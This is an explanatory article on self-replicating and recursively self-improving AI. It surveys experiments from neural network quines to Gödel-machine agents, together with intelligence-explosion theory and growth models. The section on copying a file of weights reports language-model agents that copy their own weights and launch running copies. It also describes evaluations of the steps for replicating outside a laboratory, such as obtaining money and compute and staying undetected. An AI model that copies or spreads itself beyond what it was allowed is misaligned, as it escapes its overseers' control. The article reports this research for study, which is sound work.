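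If brains are computable, evolution has already produced a machine far more capable than any before it, without a designer. Life began with simple self-copying molecules. Mutation changed the descriptions that organisms passed on, and survival and reproduction served as the evaluator. No parent had to understand its offspring or prove that they were better. Because this took roughly four billion years and an immense number of organisms, we can infer little from it about how quickly a machine that designs and tests its successors could do the same.

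## Experiments with networks and agents that copy, retrain or rewrite themselves

Researchers have run small-scale experiments in which a neural network, or a program built around one, copies itself, trains a successor or rewrites its own code. Many successors score higher than their parents, but people usually choose the evaluator, and some important part of the system stays the same.

### A network that outputs its own weights

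*Neural Network Quine* (Chang and Lipson, 2018) describes a network trained to output its own weights, much as a *quine* is a program that prints its own code. A network cannot output all its weights at once, because every extra output needs extra weights. Chang and Lipson therefore gave the network the position of one weight at a time and trained it to output that weight's value. Doing this for all 20,100 positions yields the complete set.

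The evaluator was the sum of the squared differences between the network's outputs and its true weights. Each training step changes the weights, so the target changes too. Ordinary training reduced the error from 90.16 to 32.10. Alternating between training the network and replacing its weights with its own predictions worked better. After ten rounds the error was 0.86, or about 0.0065 for a typical weight, down from 0.067 before any training. When Chang and Lipson left out the training between replacements, all the weights shrank to zero. A network whose weights are all zero copies itself perfectly, but the copying is trivial, as in von Neumann's example of a growing crystal.

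They then trained a slightly larger network both to copy itself and to recognise handwritten digits. It recognised 90.41% of the test digits, while an identical network trained only on digits recognised 96.33%, so the self-copying network made about 2.6 times as many mistakes. Its copying also got worse after the first few rounds, because training favoured digit recognition. The same weights have to do both jobs, unlike in von Neumann's design, where the extra part D is a separate piece of machinery and so does not interfere with copying.

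*Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) argues that such a network relies on outside machinery for training and copying and cannot evolve by itself. The network also depends on fixed random connections that it never outputs. With 20,100 inputs and 100 units, it has about two million of these connections, a hundred times the number of weights it reproduces.

### Copying a file of weights

A language model normally cannot read its own weights. An *agent*, a language model connected to tools such as a command line, may be able to copy the file that contains its weights and start a second copy of the model. In 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues tested this in a controlled setting. Agents using Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced a separate running copy in 50% of trials, and agents using Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B did so in 90%.

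RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025, tests the steps a model would have to complete to copy itself outside a laboratory. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of them. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models did best at simplified versions of the early steps (obtaining money and computing power) and worst at installing a copy and keeping it running.

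AISI considered success in real conditions unlikely, because an agent would have to complete many steps in a row undetected. For example, an agent with a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages has only a 13% chance of passing them all. However, AISI's scores are more than a year old, and newer models are considerably more capable. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) rated models separately on making a working copy and on continuing to copy across different computers, and found significant obstacles to persistent copying, including trouble retaining context.

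Copying a file does only part of what von Neumann's machine does. The operating system copies the file and existing software loads and runs it, so the model needs no copier or constructor of its own. The copy is also exact, so it is no more capable than the original. Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a model that reproduces this way cannot evolve, because its offspring do not vary. These tests therefore measure how well an agent can handle computers and accounts.

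### A network that trains its offspring

Hintze built a closer equivalent of von Neumann's machine. Its description is a 1,791-byte program that serves as both instructions and training data. Running the program builds a new network with about 1.2 million weights and trains it to output the program's text. A fixed environment then samples the network's output and runs the sample as the next description.

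Hintze followed one line for three generations and sampled 20 descriptions from each network. In successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of the 20 were exact copies. Every error was fatal, since almost any change breaks the program. One error changed the filename for the finished network, so the environment could not find it.

To test whether harmless changes are heritable, Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the network copies but the computer ignores. A changed word in a comment passed to all 20 offspring and then to all 20 offspring of one of those. The comments play the same role as von Neumann's part D, since they can change without stopping reproduction.

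Selection improved these networks as replicators, but it also favoured more accurate copying. A network that copies itself perfectly produces no mutations, so its line stops evolving. In a second design, the weights served as the description. Those lines broke down, stopped changing, or improved a little and then stalled. Hintze also had a model with 0.6 billion weights train its offspring on samples of the parent's output. This took billions of tokens and days of computing. The offspring learned the description almost perfectly but only part of its parent's knowledge.

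The large language model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the original description. Hintze also gave a similar task to nine leading models. Five of them wrote descriptions that reproduced for at least two generations. A content filter blocked the request to Opus 5.5. Large models can therefore design machines that reproduce, but these machines are far simpler than the models.

### AlphaZero's training against itself

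Retraining has produced much larger gains in board games. In 2017 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It started with the rules and a network with random weights, and improved by repeating four steps:

1. The network estimates how promising each move is and who is likely to win.
2. A search uses these estimates to examine hundreds of possible continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network would choose alone.
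3. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that it predicts the search's choices and the result more accurately.

Zenil and colleagues showed that a network trained only to imitate its own output can at best stay the same. AlphaZero's network instead imitated the output of a search that played better than the network alone. Each improvement to the network then made the next search stronger.

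After four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero played chess better than Stockfish, one of the strongest programs at the time. After nine hours, it won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew the rest. Most of the improvement had come in the first four hours.

AlphaZero's evaluator was exact and took almost no compute to run. People wrote the search and the training method, neither of which changed as AlphaZero improved, and its skill at chess could not help it design a better way to learn.

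### Model collapse

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) studied retraining without an evaluator. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. The models lost rare material first and eventually produced nonsense. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The deterioration was much smaller when each generation's training data included a tenth of the original articles.

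Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) showed that the result depends on discarding old data. In a simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each generation's output replaces the previous data. If the output is instead added to all earlier data, including the original, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times that of the first generation. They also found no collapse in language models trained on data accumulated this way.

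Less encouragingly, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found that even a tiny share of generated data can stop larger training sets from improving a model, according to Zhang and colleagues' review of self-referential language models. The two findings are compatible, because an error can stay below a fixed limit without shrinking as the data grows. Both findings concern generated text that nobody has checked or selected.

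### Language models that write their own training data

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, added an evaluator to this process. Their method, SEAL, trains a model to write useful training data for itself. In one experiment, a model with 7 billion weights had to learn the contents of short passages:

1. The model reads a passage and writes several different lists of conclusions from it.
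2. For each list, a separate copy of the model trains on the conclusions.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The original model trains to write more lists like the one that led to the best answers.

The table gives the percentage of questions that the model answered correctly, after learning either one passage at a time or 200 together:

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
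|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the model's conclusions, before SEAL | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's conclusions | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and the model's conclusions, after SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

SEAL's lists helped slightly more than those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model. By the data processing inequality, conclusions drawn from a passage cannot add information about the facts in it, but they can put those facts in a form that a model learns more easily during training.

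In a second experiment, a model with a billion weights chose from a menu of training settings and ways to vary the examples in visual puzzles. SEAL raised the share of successful updates from 20% to 72.5%, but settings chosen by people succeeded every time. The test used only eight puzzles, which Zweiger and colleagues had selected because the model could solve them with the right settings.

In the passage experiment, SEAL's gains became small after two rounds. The model also gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones. Evaluating each list took 30 to 45 seconds because it required training and testing a copy of the model. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a model could in principle write any program for updating itself, but SEAL lets it supply only data and settings to a fixed training method.

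### Agents that do the work of a training team

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) gives agents more control over the process. The researchers used it to improve NVIDIA's 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model at logic puzzles, in four rounds over several weeks. In each round, eight agents started from the same model and training code, and a person had checked the code. One agent repeated the standard training to measure random variation, while the others each tried a different kind of change, such as a new mix of data. Another agent summarised the results, and yet another rewrote the instructions for the next round.

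The system had two evaluators, an internal test and the public leaderboard of an NVIDIA competition:

| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In the third round, the agents greatly improved the internal score, partly by raising results on equation puzzles from about 0.65 to as high as 0.82, but the leaderboard score hardly changed. In the fourth round, the agents were therefore told to try changes that might lower the internal score but raise the leaderboard score, which did raise the leaderboard score. The final model ranked eighth among roughly 4,000 entries, with a score just below the best human score of 0.87.

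Shi and colleagues regard this change of direction as a discovery about the research process that goes beyond ordinary optimisation. But people had already written fixed rules instructing the system to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to watch for gaps between the two scores. The agents therefore had to work out what to try next, but not which evaluator to trust. They also used leaderboard results to guide their search, so the final score may slightly overstate how well the model would do on new puzzles. The evidence comes from one run on one benchmark, and the gains per round fell from 0.02 to 0.01.

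Every round started again from the original Nemotron model and carried over only the written instructions, so the better models did not help to produce later ones either. Shi and colleagues also ran the system on models with 120 and 550 billion parameters. It completed the process, but there was no human result for comparison.

The computer scientist Peter Bentley, quoted in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, doubts that experiments like this lead to recursive self-improvement. He points out that programs have improved through feedback for decades. He thinks a system would also have to improve its own training and hardware, and test the results exhaustively in the real world. A-Evolve-Training does show that agents can improve a training procedure. But its internal score was misleading and almost sent the search in the wrong direction, which supports Bentley's point about testing.

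### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Rewriting the program around a language model is much cheaper than retraining the model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with an agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The original Gödel machine accepts only changes that it can prove beneficial, whereas this one tests them. Each of its 80 rounds had three steps:

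1. The system chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies the records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The system tests the successor on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, the share of solved tasks rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Successors could view and replace parts of a file instead of the whole file, make several attempts, and have a model choose the best one. Newer models score far higher, but the relevant comparison is between agents using the same model.

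Two control runs tested the design. In one, the original agent made all the changes instead of its improved descendants. This run progressed at first but soon levelled off, which is direct evidence of a recursive effect in which agents that had become better at programming also produced better successors. The other control had no archive and always modified the latest working version, so one bad change could hold back everything after it. In the full run, the best agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their parents and would have been discarded by a system that kept only improvements.

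The changes also helped when the researchers switched to a different model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the final agent solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19% for the original agent. The final agent from the SWE-bench run also solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, about twice as many as the original, so the improvement extended beyond the tasks that guided the search.

The language model never changed, and the agents could not alter the rules for choosing parents or keeping the archive. Zhang, Hu and colleagues left out retraining because of its cost, and they acknowledge that the fixed model limits what the system can achieve. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and they do not know whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer run.

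### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent which does well on programming tests will also be good at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues checked this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025) by comparing the scores used to choose parents with the best results among their descendants. The correlation was only 0.29 on SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

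Their own system scores a parent by the combined test results of the parent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests, and its descendants pass 10 of 40. Agent B passes only 4 of 10, but its descendants pass 26 of 40. The combined rates are 32% for A and 60% for B, so the system is more likely to choose B, although A itself scored higher. When Wang and colleagues compared combined rates like these with the best later results, leaving out test results that would have made the comparison circular, they found correlations of 0.78 and 0.63.

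They also proved that a system with perfect knowledge of each agent's future descendants could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters and that tests are repeatable. A real system can only predict an agent's future descendants from the ones it has already produced.

In a test on 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine both started at 40% and reached 56.7% and 53.3% respectively. The difference was only two tasks, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine used less than half the computing time. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised a stronger starting agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 related tasks not used in the search, the improved agent scored 40.1%, up from 34.8% for the starting agent, so about two-thirds of the gain carried over. A leading human-designed agent with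 the same language model solved 39.6% of those tasks, one fewer than the improved agent.

### Letting the evaluator change

*Hyperagents* (2026) also lets an agent edit the previously fixed procedure that proposes changes to its code. The evaluator remained fixed until *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) allowed it to change too. "Red Queen" refers to the biological hypothesis that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

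Their system divides the search into periods, in each of which a single evaluator grades all the agents. Meanwhile, the system develops possible replacements for that evaluator and tests them on a fixed set of cases with known answers, such as code that people have accepted or rejected. At the end of the period, the best candidate takes over if it beats the current evaluator on those cases. The system then deletes the old evaluator's grades, because they are not comparable with the new ones.

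For programming, an evolving code reviewer supplemented ordinary tests. The table shows the percentage of new tasks that agents using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, depending on how much reasoning the model was set to do:

| Reasoning | Simple agent | Agent from search with a fixed evaluator | Agent from search with an evolving reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8 | 75.0 | 82.1 |
| Medium | 76.8 | 78.6 | 85.7 |
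| High | 83.0 | 82.1 | 85.7 |

The evolving reviewer led to the best agent at every level of reasoning. That agent's lead over the simple agent fell from 13.3 points to 2.7 as reasoning increased, which suggests that its better code partly made up for a lack of reasoning.

Scientific papers have no automatic test of quality, so a panel of four AI reviewers judged them. The panel accepted 40.5% of papers from the best evolved writer and 21.8% from the writer developed with a fixed evaluator. This evidence is weaker because one reviewer accepted 86% of the evolved writer's papers and another only 5%, a third came from the same search as the writer, and no human reviewer read the papers.

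On mathematical proofs, the best evolved agent averaged 4.33 out of 7 and a human-designed system averaged 4.07, each with an uncertainty of about 0.4. When Iacob and colleagues left out the grader that their search had produced, the evolved agent scored 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08, so the evolved agent was no better.

Changing the evaluator can also correct a bias. A reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues then rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. This search found a reviewer that accepted both kinds of paper at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the known decisions.

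### The parts that stayed fixed

The experiments that raised performance differ in what they changed, but each depended on something outside the process to identify better successors:

| System | What changed | What stayed fixed | Final authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Network weights | Search and training method | Rules of the game |
| SEAL | Weights and training data | Method of updating the weights | Questions with known answers |
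| A-Evolve-Training | Training procedure and instructions | Starting model | Leaderboard |
| Darwin and Huxley Gödel Machines | Agent's code | Language model | Programming tests |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Agent's code and evaluators | Language model | Tests and human decisions |

AlphaZero had by far the most reliable evaluator and made by far the largest gain. Systems without any outside check do much worse. In Self-Refine, a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers. Zhang and colleagues report in their review that the improvement levels off after a few rounds. They also cite work by Jie Huang and colleagues showing that models often make their reasoning worse when they revise it without outside feedback.

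The Red Queen Gödel Machine departs from the simplest version of this pattern because its evaluators improve along with its agents, though it still relies on fixed human decisions to choose those evaluators. *EvoTrainer* (2026) departs from another part of the pattern by revising both a model's training procedure and the tools for diagnosing training problems. Its models matched or exceeded those trained with human-designed procedures for mathematics and programming, but these results were also measured against an outside standard.

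Hintze's networks are the strongest exception. Both the weights and the program that trains them can change, and the offspring are judged only by their success at reproducing. The networks became better at reproducing, but they had no other task to improve at.

These results do not prove that self-improvement needs a fixed outside standard. Researchers need one to measure progress, so a published experiment will nearly always include one, even if the system could have improved without it. Researchers kept the language model fixed in the Gödel machine experiments partly because of cost, which is less of an obstacle for AI companies that use agents to help train their own models.

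## What recursive self-improvement would require

In all of these experiments, people still did a large part of the work. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good considered what would happen if machines did all of it. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

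Good (1962) had already sketched a route to such a machine. Engineers would first build one with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. They could match a human baby's latent intelligence for many times the expense, and the baby Newton's for a little more. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

The argument has a gap, because a machine that designs better than people do can design something better than people's best machine, but not necessarily something better than itself. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, closes the gap by noting that people designed the first such machine, so if it can design something better than anything people can design, it can design something better than itself. The same reasoning has to hold for its successor and for every machine after that.

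### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers divides the argument into three premises, each of which applies only if nothing prevents the systems from using their abilities. Possible obstacles include a disaster, a ban and a lack of interest in building successors.

| Premise | Support | Way to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence: there will be AI as intelligent as people | Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and a machine could emulate a brain | Brains do something that no machine can copy |
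| Extension: soon afterwards, there will be AI more intelligent than any person | People can usually improve a method that works | Human intelligence is near a limit, or the method cannot be extended |
| Amplification: soon after that, there will be AI far beyond any person | Each system can design a better one | Each step adds less than the one before |

The extension premise depends on how people build the first human-level system. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents cannot have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Making a brain emulation more accurate also would not make it more intelligent than the original brain. Engineers can extend a learning algorithm, however, by improving it or running it for longer.

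The amplification premise depends on Chalmers's *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in ability brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design successors. Let G(*x*) measure some ability of a system *x*, and let G′(*x*) be the highest G of any system that *x* can create. Under the thesis, increasing G by some factor increases G′ by at least the same factor. If people can create a system with δ times their own ability, where δ is above 1, that system can create one with at least δ times its own ability. After *n* generations, ability has grown by a factor of at least δ^*n*.

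If each generation is 10% more capable than the last, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. But Chalmers also considers gains that halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. The total gain then never exceeds about 21%, however many generations there are.

Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He replies that fairly small differences in design ability can have large effects, since Turing helped produce the computer and an average person would have produced nothing important. This single comparison between two people is weak evidence for a law that would have to hold across a long series of machines.

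Whether the thesis holds also depends on the scale used to measure ability. If an ability doubles in every generation, its logarithm rises by only a fixed amount each time, so the logarithm's proportional gains shrink. Chalmers therefore allows G to be something more specific than intelligence, such as programming ability. The argument then also requires that the abilities people care about rise with G, which may be true of scientific ability but not of wisdom.

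Prinz (2013) objects that the induction implies that the singularity already exists. That would follow only if some existing system had already started a chain of proportional steps, whereas Chalmers argues that one could start. The chain also doesn't have to continue forever. Muehlhauser (2012) points out, in reply to another critic, that an explosion in Chalmers's sense only requires a program to improve itself until it vastly outperforms people.

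### Levels of self-improvement

Many programs change themselves without starting anything like an explosion. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* distinguishes three levels:

- *Self-modification* changes a program's code without making it better. Some computer viruses rewrite themselves to avoid detection, for example.
- *Weak self-improvement* raises performance within a fixed method, as when a program tunes its own settings. The easy gains come first, and later ones are smaller and rarer.
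- *Strong self-improvement*, or recursive self-improvement, also raises the ability to improve. Such a system could replace its whole method with a different one, and do so more than once.

A compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions and makes them faster, can optimize its own code. Yampolskiy suggests this might make it 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second, with the gains soon falling to zero. The compiler runs faster, but it finds no new ways to speed up programs. Buying more memory doesn't count as recursive improvement either, though designing a faster kind of memory would.

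Zhang and colleagues place nearly all current language models and agents at the weak level. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a partial exception. Its later agents were better at producing successors, but its language model never changed.

Yampolskiy also describes strong self-improvement as free from diminishing returns. This combines two separate properties, the system's research ability and the difficulty of the remaining discoveries. Both may increase, and the outcome then depends on which increases faster.

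### Wang's definition

Wang gives a formal definition that leaves out the question of diminishing returns. It needs a finite set of programs, each of which can generate other programs in the set, and a score for each program, where lower is better. The system starts with one program and repeats two steps:

1. The current program generates a candidate.
2. If the candidate has a better score, it replaces the current program.

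The score should measure how good a program is at leading to good programs. Wang uses the expected number of steps needed to reach the best program in the set. In his example there are four programs, and p₁ is the best:

| Current program | Chance of generating p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Expected steps to p₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₂ | 75% | 0 | 25% | 0 | 1.33 |
| p₃ | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2.67 |
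| p₄ | 0 | 58% | 0 | 42% | 3.06 |

If p₃ ran until it generated p₁ directly, it would need four steps on average. Switching to p₂ when possible reduces the average to 2.67. The program p₄ can never generate p₁ directly, but it reaches p₁ through p₂. A modest program can therefore lead to the best one if it can find a program that searches better than it does.

In simulations with up to about a million programs, the number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of programs. Finding the best of a million programs by trying them at random would take about half a million steps on average. However, Wang computed the scores in advance, and he acknowledges that this takes longer than checking every program. The simulations show how quickly a system could improve if it had an ideal evaluator that required no computation.

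### Access to one's own description

Programs in Wang's definition generate other programs but don't have to read their own code. Zhang and colleagues argue that lasting self-improvement does require a program to read its own code. They compare the requirement to von Neumann's threshold, and call a system's ability to simulate and evaluate its own operation *introspection*. Their paper's theorems are much narrower than its conjecture.

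One theorem applies to programs that contain a description of themselves and can run it, evaluate the result and write a modified successor. It shows that a finite series of self-modifications can turn any such program into any program text. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change and a rule that steps through all possible texts. Like the machine that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on, this method eventually produces every good program but does not identify which ones are good.

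Another theorem shows that a description is necessary under certain conditions. Suppose that a finite program can work out and carry out any specified edit to any part of itself, and still do so afterwards. The argument has three steps:

1. One possible edit changes nothing. To carry it out, the program has to write out its own complete text.
2. A finite text cannot contain a complete copy of itself as a smaller part.
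3. The program must therefore store a description from which it can rebuild the text, together with the machinery for doing so.

The theorem assumes that nobody gives the program its own code and that the program itself computes each edit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if these assumptions do not hold, a system can change without an internal description of itself. For example, an operating system can give a program its own file, and mutation can alter a program that computes nothing about itself.

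Zhang and colleagues conjecture that AI systems below some level of self-modelling, which they call the *introspection threshold*, will stall or deteriorate, while those above it can keep improving. The theorems do not establish this, because they concern the ability to make every possible edit, and a system might improve for a long time by making only a few kinds. Zhang and colleagues also see no evidence that any current language model is above the threshold, partly because a model's weights are far too large for it to read at once. They describe this as an assessment of the design and do not claim to derive it from a theorem.

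A system that trains a new model as its successor does not need most of this. An agent can write training code, collect data, start a training run and compare the result with the previous model without reading its own weights. It would do the same work if the previous model had come from another company. For the process to continue, the successor must be able to use the training code, which can be kept in an ordinary file. The process therefore requires a description of how to build a successor, but no model has to contain that description or understand itself.

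Evolution needed even less understanding, and Chalmers mentions it as a possible indirect example of less intelligent systems creating more intelligent ones.

Self-knowledge might still help a system choose better changes. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the evidence that language models have special access to themselves and found it mixed. Felix Binder and colleagues found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Siyuan Song and colleagues tested 21 models and found no such advantage. If Song's result holds generally, a model has to run tests to find the faults in its own design, as it would with any other model.

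### A way to propose changes

A self-improving system needs a source of changes, but the changes can be accidental, as they are in von Neumann's machines and living things. Yampolskiy contrasts searching through all possible programs, which is guaranteed to work but would take far too long, with using scientific skill to design and test a replacement. He considers it an open problem whether any system can deliberately invent a more capable one.

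Small changes can lead to a design that no further small change improves. Chalmers thinks this is less likely when a design can vary in an enormous number of ways, because one of them will probably still improve it. A designer can also jump to a completely different design, which mutation rarely does. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive of weaker agents served a similar purpose.

Recursive improvement also requires a system's proposals to get better as the system does. AlphaZero's proposals improved in one sense, because a stronger network made the next search stronger, but its training method never changed.

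### An evaluator that remains valid

A self-improving system has to select better successors more often than worse ones. Its selection does not have to be perfect, and by Rice's theorem no general evaluator could be. Suppose that in each round the system chooses between one candidate a step better and one a step worse. If it chooses correctly 60% of the time, it will advance 20 steps in 100 rounds on average. If its accuracy falls to 50% as the candidates become harder to judge, it will stop advancing on average.

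A fixed test can lose accuracy in several ways. For example, it cannot rank candidates once they all get full marks, and a candidate may exploit a weakness in it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

A measure that was useful for earlier models may also stop tracking what people want from later ones. *Pretraining loss* measures how poorly a language model predicts text before it receives further training on tasks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers whether AI companies could use it to set common limits on progress. Jared Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, and he compared loss with an index that combines many tests of ability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news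 report on his article, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

An evaluator that used only loss would rank GPT-4.5 above o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher on the index. Further training by reinforcement learning had raised o3's ability without changing the loss. Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate loss once it became a target.

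Some evaluators stay accurate at any level of ability. A chess match between a parent and its successor tests two very strong programs as fairly as two weak ones, and a proof checker works equally well on easy and hard theorems. But an accurate evaluator does not guarantee that improvement is possible. Checkers has been solved, for example, so a program can play it perfectly, and no successor could play it better.

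### The growth condition

Even with good proposals and a reliable evaluator, improvement slows if each discovery takes much more work than the last. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats the intelligence explosion as a question about growth from "cognitive reinvestment", in which a system uses its intelligence to become more intelligent. A simple model shows when such growth accelerates.

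Let Q be the quality of AI software and E the total research effort so far. Suppose that

Q = E^*r*,

where *r* measures the returns to research. If AI systems do all the research and the hardware stays the same, effort per month is proportional to Q. The length of each doubling follows in three steps:

1. To double Q, the total effort E has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*).
2. The next doubling starts from a total that is 2^(1/*r*) times as large, so it takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much additional work.
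3. The systems now work twice as fast. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last.

If *r* is above 1, this factor is below 1 and each doubling is faster than the one before. If *r* is below 1, each doubling is slower. The table measures time in units of the first doubling:

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings | Time for all doublings |
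|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 14.5 | 53.5 | no limit |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 3.3 | 3.4 |

With *r* = 1.2, if the first doubling took a year, the model would predict infinitely many doublings within about nine years. No physical system can do that, so the model must fail before then. Returns would fall as software approached the best possible for its hardware. For example, OpenAI's proof of November 2026 shows that no exact method of matrix multiplication can have an exponent below 9/4.

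When *r* is 0.7, quality keeps improving. In the long run, it grows as time to the power 7/3, so it increases about fivefold whenever the elapsed time doubles. Chalmers's chain of generations could therefore continue even with *r* below 1, but the claim that great improvement would come soon fails. His case in which gains halve each time is much more pessimistic, because the total improvement then has a ceiling.

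An earlier argument about speed gave dramatic results because it assumed that every doubling of speed takes the same amount of work. Chalmers quotes a 1996 version by Yudkowsky, in which computing speed doubles after every two years of work, as the researchers experience time. If the researchers are programs running on the new computers, the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, all within four years. In the model above, each doubling takes more work than the last, by a factor of 1.78 when *r* is 1.2 and 2.69 when *r* is 0.7.

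### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate *r* from past progress by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs, as Davidson (2026) describes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* For example, if efficiency triples while total research input doubles, *r* is log 3 / log 2, or about 1.6.

Efficiency here means how little computation a model needs to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates it from models' scores and the computing power used to train them. It uses a statistical analysis to separate the gains due to better software from those due to more computation. Research input is harder to measure because it includes people of varying skill as well as the computers that run their experiments.

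The published estimates fall on both sides of 1, so they do not settle whether progress would speed up or slow down. For the chess program Stockfish, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated about 0.8 in 2024. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a midpoint of 1.2 on a ratio scale. Each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last at the low end of that range, and 0.6 times as long at the high end.

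In a later article, Davidson examines a bias that could make the estimates too high. Some methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In his invented example, a method makes small runs 1.1 times as efficient, but it makes runs that are 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Past estimates of progress include the benefit of moving to larger runs, but a software-only loop would have to work with roughly constant computing power.

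In his example, a company uses 10^25 operations to train a model in 2025 and 3 × 10^25 to train a better one in 2026. With the old methods, the 2026 model would have needed 10^26 operations, so the new methods seem 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the bias, the company should test the new methods with only 10^25 operations. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that result, the new methods are actually 2.5 times as efficient.

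With these invented numbers, an estimate of *r* would fall from 1.2 to about 0.9, enough to change an explosion into a slowdown. Davidson expects the real correction to be small because he thinks companies measure progress every few months, and training runs grow little in that time. He asks companies to publish the data needed to check this.

### Whether scarce computing power would stall the loop

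AI research needs computers to run experiments, but the growth condition treats research effort as something AI systems can supply by thinking alone. A thousand extra researchers would help little if they all had to wait for the same chips. How much extra researchers would speed up progress depends on how easily their labour can replace computing power.

A model that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes from Ryan Greenblatt makes software progress proportional to

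(labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45.

Labour includes the work of both people and AI. If computing power is fixed and labour grows in proportion to Q, doubling Q makes research only 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − 0.55) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1.82. When *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 22% longer than the last, compared with 11% less time in the earlier calculation.

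This probably overstates the obstacle, because better software also lets experiments use less computation. If a new method halves the computation needed for a certain result, the same chips can produce twice as many results. If every experiment benefited, both inputs would grow with Q, and the threshold would return to 1. However, methods that help only in large training runs need large experiments, which would still compete for the same chips.

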